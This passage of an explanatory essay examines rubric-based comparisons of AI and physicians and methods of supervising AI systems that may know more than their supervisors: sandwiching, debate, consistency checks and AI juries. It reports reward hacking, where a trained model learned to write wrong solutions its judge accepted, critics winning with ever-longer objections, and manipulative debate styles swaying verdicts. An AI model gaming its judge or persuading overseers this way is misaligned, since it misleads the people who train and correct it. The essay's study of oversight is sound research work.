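The letter to *Science* objects that the rubric rewards long answers. One question, about a patient who is losing weight, has 19 points spread over 22 items. An abdominal CT scan earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford food. Most questions have no penalty for ordering unnecessary tests.

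Whether a rubric penalizes unnecessary tests can determine who scores higher. Suppose a rubric lists 20 tests worth one point each. A doctor names seven of them and nothing else, and scores 35%. An AI proposes 30 tests, 17 of which are on the rubric, and scores 85%. If each of the 13 unnecessary tests cost a point, the AI would score 20% and the doctor would win. Neither scoring method is obviously right, since some extra tests are harmless and others, such as a biopsy, are not.

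Something similar happened in another of the experiments, where o1-preview suggested tests for published cases. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, it proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. The scorers rated this list "helpful", which earned one point out of two.

The objection is sound, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-4 also tends to write long answers, but it scored only eight points higher than the doctors. For length to explain o1-preview's result, its answers would have to be much more exhaustive than GPT-4's. Rescoring the existing answers with a limit on the number of suggestions, or with a penalty for harmful ones, would test this.

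Brodeur and colleagues do not seem to have replied to the letter. They acknowledge in their paper that results on neat teaching cases may overstate how well AI handles ordinary medical records, but that is a separate problem from the one raised in the letter.

The letter also points out that five of the six experiments compared o1 with doctors' scores from earlier studies. In the management cases, the earlier team had graded the doctors, and two new graders scored only o1-preview, so the new graders must have known they were grading an AI. If one set of graders was stricter, that would look like a difference between the AI and the doctors. The difference in strictness would have to be enormous to produce a gap of 48 points, but the size of the gap is unreliable because the graders were different and the new ones knew they were scoring an AI. The result suggests that o1-preview covers more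 of what experts want to see than an individual doctor does, but it doesn't show that the patients would be better off.

### What the other experiments add

Some of the comparisons that give less credit for long lists were closer. On six diagnostic cases that have never been public, o1-preview scored 20 points higher than doctors with conventional resources, but the 95% interval runs from just below zero to 41. In another set of teaching cases, it was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that nobody should miss.

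Some of the 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* may have been in o1-preview's training data, which could have raised its accuracy. Brodeur and colleagues found that it was 79.8% accurate on cases published before its training cutoff and 73.5% accurate on later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But these percentages imply that only 34 cases were published after the cutoff, too few to rule out that memorization raised accuracy on the earlier cases by ten percentage points or more.

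The paper comes closest to comparing an AI with a group in its experiment on probabilities. In an earlier study, 553 practitioners estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test. An expert panel worked out the correct ranges from published research, so the reference standard did not depend on what the practitioners believed. The practitioners' median estimate is a simple way of pooling their opinions.

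The preprint gives 12 of these medians. The median of o1-preview's answers was closer to the right range on ten, practically level on one and further away on one. For heart disease after a positive stress test, the right range was 2% to 11%, the practitioners' median was 70% and o1-preview's was 10.9%.

The exception was a urinary infection, for which the probability after a positive test should have been no higher than 8.3%. The practitioners' median estimate was 80% and o1-preview's was 90%. The model may have learned this mistake from what clinicians write. If the practitioners' median had been the reference standard, o1-preview's estimate for the infection would have seemed nearly right and its estimate for the heart disease badly wrong.

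This is real but limited evidence that an AI can beat a group's pooled opinion. More than half of the practitioners were still in training, and 12 estimates from a few short cases are a narrow test. It also doesn't show whether o1-preview could have beaten the experts who set the ranges.

### Criteria written by physicians

HealthBench Professional, which Hicks and colleagues introduced in 2026, relies on rubrics throughout. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes its 525 cases, in each of which a model must write the next reply in a conversation with a clinician. Physicians wrote separate criteria for every case. According to Becker's' *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, the results were:

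| | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

The physicians had unlimited time and internet access, more generous conditions than in normal practice. About a third of the cases came from physicians deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and the test overrepresents the hardest conversations. That selection probably hurt the models more than the physicians. But OpenAI built both the test and the product that won it. GPT-5.4 alone led the physicians by 4.4 points, and the workspace added another 10.9. If the workspace's developers had the same idea of a good answer as the test's developers, some of that gain would come from matching OpenAI's preferences.

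A rubric, unlike a consensus label, doesn't guarantee its makers a perfect score, which is how physicians could score under half marks on criteria written by physicians. Listing everything a reply could usefully contain is easier than fitting it all into one reply. A physician answering a colleague may also leave out what the colleague already knows. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* names completeness as one of the qualities its rubrics assess, alongside accuracy, safety and communication.

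GPT-5.4 outscored physicians on a rubric, but whether its advice was better is harder to say. HealthBench Professional adjusts scores for length, which reduces the advantage of long replies, although a short reply can still recommend an unnecessary biopsy. The grader is also an AI, and HealthBench's check of its grader established only agreement with physicians, not accuracy.

Rubric scores still have a ceiling, because a model gets full marks for including everything the physicians asked for and no credit for a better treatment they hadn't thought of. If the physicians were wrong about a treatment, a model that recommends the correct one loses marks. The test can therefore show that a model meets the criteria better than individual physicians do, but not that it knows more than the physicians who wrote them.

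*GAPS* (2025) criticises the original HealthBench because people chose its criteria and weights without explaining why some mattered more than others or formally linking them to the strength of the medical evidence. *GAPS* instead generates rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines, which should make the scoring more consistent and easier to check. PhysicianBench, another test that *InclusionMed* describes, uses software to check part of the work, such as whether an AI entered the right information in a patient's record. This removes some of the graders' discretion, although someone still has to decide what the right information is.

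Guidelines are often better than one physician's opinion, but experts write them too. Kaul and Khurshid argue that medical AI should eventually help write guidelines, not just follow them, and that developers should train it on patients' outcomes. If an AI learned from those outcomes that a recommended drug did more harm than good and advised against it, the AI would lose points on a rubric taken from the guideline.

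## What does this mean for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors?

Chatbot developers also depend on human judgement to train and test their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the chatbot to write answers that the second model rates highly. This is a sensible way to teach a chatbot that knows less than the people comparing its answers, but those people will mark down a correct answer when they mistakenly believe it is wrong.

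In the running example, if developers trained an AI with a true accuracy of 95% until it always agreed with the panel, its accuracy would fall to 89.6%. Supervisors who see only that an AI disagrees with them can't tell whether it is right, has made a mistake or is misleading them, because each lowers its score in the same way.

The comparison with medicine is limited because a chatbot, unlike software that reads scans, gives reasons that can persuade the people judging it. Training it on people's approval rewards convincing answers as well as correct ones. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which giving one side of an AI-written debate a manipulative style shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

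Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably judge a stronger system. Weak-to-strong generalization relies on the student model becoming more accurate than the teacher's labels it was trained on. Other methods try to improve the supervisor's judgement, or to find errors without relying on that judgement.

### Questions that only experts can answer

A method of supervision is hard to test if nobody knows the right answers. Sandwiching avoids this problem by using questions that experts can answer but the supervisors can't. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Cotra proposed the technique in 2021, and Irving and Askell had anticipated it in 2019. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes three roles. A non-expert supervises the model with the method under test, the model does the work, and an expert who took no part judges the result.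 The method is good if the non-expert gets results from the model that are nearly as good as an expert would get.

The chest X-ray study by Huh and colleagues has a similar structure, with pathology and CT in the expert's place. The AI helped the radiologists, but they would have been right more often if they had accepted all its answers.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test. They collected 1,886 questions with known answers, ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception, and gave them to GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people. In the main comparison, the model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the participants' majority answer was correct on 49.9%.

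The team then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone, a lead of less than one question on a 122-question test. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on questions it got wrong. People had mostly learned to accept the model's correct answers, which does little to help a supervisor catch the wrong ones.

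The participants were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have gained 8.9 points. The team's best rule, which compared their confidence, gained 0.4 points.

Sandwiching can show that a method fails, but a success is harder to interpret because the method must also work on questions that no expert can answer, which sandwiching can't test. Sandwiching also uses the experts' answers as its reference standard, so a model loses points when it is right and the experts are wrong.

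Experts can sometimes rule out an answer without knowing the right one. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can still say that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses judgements like this to estimate an AI's accuracy on questions too broad for any single expert. In the simplest case, each question has *k* possible answers and an expert correctly rules out one wrong answer, chosen at random. The AI's right answers always survive, and its wrong ones are ruled out with probability 1/(*k* − 1). Therefore

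accuracy = 1 − (*k* − 1) × share of the AI's answers that experts rule out

With five possible answers, an AI that loses 5% of its answers this way is right about 80% of the time. The estimate doesn't require a complete answer key, but the experts must be right about the answers they exclude. If cardiologists wrongly dismiss an unusual form of heart disease, an AI that recognises it will again lose points.

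### Debate and critiques

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AIs argue for different answers and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. The method relies on a lie being harder to defend than the truth when an able opponent is looking for flaws. If it is, the judge only needs to follow the argument, which may be much easier than finding the answer.

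Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this with little-known scientific and technological developments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Each participant picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. In a comparison group, a single AI argued for one statement, sometimes the false one. The team also tried AI models as judges.

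| Judge | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One AI arguing | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One AI arguing | 84.4% | 76.6% |

The gain for people is encouraging, but the percentages imply only 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it, when guessing would get about 46 right. The people who read a debate also started out ten percentage points less accurate than those who heard one side, and their nine-point lead at the end could be due to chance. Debate probably helped people correct false beliefs, but these results don't establish that it works better than one-sided advice.

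The results for AI judges matter because people are too slow to judge every answer in a training run. Debate clearly helped GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to do worse with debate, but the drop was not statistically significant.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation for such mixed results. One AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a second criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. Adding the second AI improved the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and had no effect in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate with rebuttals.

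In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. When a retina specialist in Krause's study pointed out a speck of dust, the others could check for themselves, like the judges in the successful pairings. If nobody can check a judgement, a judge who reads a critique of it has to decide whom to trust.

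Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring in advance whether the critic outperforms the judge, but that requires knowing the correct answers. A developer can make this measurement for programs, but not for the questions where a critic was needed in the first place.

During training, the model can also learn what its judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker AI's verdicts as the reward. They set aside the correct answers to measure true accuracy. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Anyone who saw only the judge's scores would have thought the model was still improving.

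When the team trained the same model as a critic too, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. Accuracy then held up, which matters more than the higher peak because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Critics can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, even against correct solutions. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a short critique may leave out something the judge needs. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could tell that the critic was winning unfairly.

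### Errors that show without an answer key

Supervisors who don't know the right answer can sometimes still catch a model contradicting itself. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

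Researchers tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. If a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring it doesn't change who should win. Leela scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Across 200,000 such positions, its score changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Large errors were rare, but a beginner could recognise them. A search that targeted contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

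The same idea works for a yes/no diagnosis. Mirroring a knee X-ray doesn't change whether the knee has osteoarthritis. If an AI changes its answer for 10% of X-rays when they are mirrored, exactly one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 5% of all its answers are wrong and its accuracy is at most 95%. The check sets no lower limit on accuracy, because an AI that called every knee healthy would never change its answer. Consistency checks can therefore show that a model is worse than people thought, but not that it is better than its supervisors.

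Consistency may still be a useful clue to accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that AI forecasters that contradicted themselves less tended to make more accurate forecasts. That doesn't make consistency a safe target for training, since a model can become more consistent by making its mistakes consistent with one another.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) nevertheless had some success with this approach, training models on their own answers, chosen to be coherent with each other. On three tasks, this worked as well as training on the answer key and better than training on labels from crowdworkers. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet did about as well on average as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. The method seems able to draw out what a model already knows, but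 it doesn't guard against a false belief that fits everything else the model believes.

### Juries of AI models

Developers can also replace the human panel with several AI models. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, tested a jury of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on 300 cases from South African public hospitals. For each case, two physicians agreed on a diagnosis, then scored an AI's diagnosis, and sometimes the ward doctors' diagnosis, from 1 to 5. The jury scored the same diagnoses, treating the physicians' own diagnosis as correct.

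The jury was stricter than the physicians but ranked the diagnoses in a similar order. Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error when the physicians considered a diagnosis dangerous and another evaluator rated its safety at least three points higher. The jury's severe error rate was 4.2%, compared with 16.7% for separate human panels. But those panels re-scored only 30 of the diagnoses and made at most two severe errors, so the comparison is weak.

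These are also errors only by the first panel's standard. In one case, the physicians called a diagnosis dangerous for leaving out tuberculosis, but the diagnosis included it. At least one AI model had rated that diagnosis as much safer, and the study counted this as a severe error. In another case, the physicians were probably right, because they knew the patient's age and the jury did not. Since the models received the physicians' diagnoses as the truth, the study shows how well the models apply an expert panel's answers, not whether they could correct them.

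The jury was more useful for finding cases worth checking. When it scored AI diagnoses against the ward doctors' original diagnoses, the physicians were more likely to later reject the ward's diagnosis in cases with low safety scores. A hospital could use such scores to decide which patients' diagnoses should be reviewed again, whether the AI or the ward turns out to be right. To estimate how often the ward was wrong, the hospital would also have to review a random sample of the other cases.

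A jury's votes are worth less if its members make the same mistakes. Of the eight severe errors that at least one model made, two or more models made five, and the jury did no better than o3 alone. Statisticians summarise this as the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)·ρ]

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, each judge counts fully, and if ρ is 1, the panel is worth one judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured it for several panels.

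| Judges | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small ones (Hossain) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Kohli's nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. The whole panel was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than its best member (71.8%). However, the effective number measures information rather than accuracy. In Hossain's tests, the three leading models voting together were right more often than the mixed panel of eleven (93.3% against 91.5%).

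*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. This is worrying if the errors are real, but some could be mistakes in the answer key. Kohli's key was the majority opinion of 100 people, and in about half of the errors that all nine models shared, the models called sentences contradictory when the majority hadn't. That could be a shared mistake or a stricter idea of contradiction.

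Mistakes in the answer key would affect the most accurate judges most. Suppose three judges are each right 97% of the time and make independent errors, but 5% of the labels are wrong. Each judge would score about 92%, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.59, because a wrong label counts against all three. Hossain's three leading models scored 91% to 93%, with a correlation of 0.56.

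The models also learn from similar data, so this doesn't prove that wrong labels explain the result. Hossain and colleagues showed that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation for their ten weaker judges, but those judges make so many mistakes of their own that a few bad labels make little difference. To find out, someone would have to check the items that all the leading models "got wrong" against evidence from outside the key. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors between two different kinds of AI judge, but likewise could not separate the effects of shared training from those of disagreements between human raters or unwritten conventions.

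Discussion among judges does not reliably solve this problem. Carro and colleagues told AI judges what to believe about a topic, showed them a debate and then made them reach a consensus. When most judges on a three-judge panel started with the correct belief, discussion reduced accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9%. Voting without discussion did better, and so did letting seven judges from five different models discuss without having to agree.

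### Forecasts and proofs

Probability forecasts are scored against later events, so an AI can outscore the best experts without their agreement. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of the ten best AI forecasters with ten professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is no evidence of a real difference (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

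Four of the professionals still outscored every individual AI. A team of all 274 AI forecasters trailed the professionals by 12 points, much further than the team of the best ten, but the organisers could pick the best ten only after scoring forecasts against actual events. Another test's organisers reported that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If AI forecasters become better than the human experts, the same tests will show it.

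Mathematics has an even stricter check. Software can test every step of a proof written in a formal language against the rules of logic, even if mathematicians find the argument unconvincing or don't understand it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended and judge everything about the proof other than its correctness.

First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. About 30 human experts reviewed the solutions double blind, scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Proof-checking software could in principle replace them in judging correctness, but not in judging whether a proof is well explained or credits earlier authors properly.

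### Can supervision rest on consequences?

One view is that supervisors don't need to know as much as the model if they can check what follows from its answers, such as whether a program passes its tests or a patient recovers. Developers could train models on tasks with such checks and use the same tasks to find out which methods of supervision work. They could check a random sample of cases, rather than every answer, to estimate how often the model is wrong.

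The other view is that the most important judgements have no such check. Xu and colleagues give the examples of subtle deception, conflicts with human values and the long-term effects of an AI's actions. Kenton and colleagues add open-ended research and summarising long documents. They tested debate on mathematics because it has answers, although developers most need debate for questions that have none.

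The disagreement is largely about whether methods that work on checkable tasks also work on tasks that can't be checked, and there is little evidence that they do. Elasky and colleagues call this a hypothesis for their own method. When Xu and colleagues split hard questions into smaller parts for people to answer, accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long passages but did not rise on three tests of spotting deception. Elasky and colleagues also cite Engels and colleagues, who found that every supervision method they tested, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

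The first view applies to more questions than it may seem to, because evidence can favour the right side even when it is weak or slow to arrive, as deaths over five years can in medicine. But some questions depend on what people value, such as how much risk to a few is acceptable for a benefit to many. A model may predict the consequences better than its supervisors without having a better answer. Other questions have factual answers, but the evidence arrives too late. If supervisors release a new system on a model's mistaken advice that it is safe, they may learn of the mistake only through the accident they wanted to prevent.
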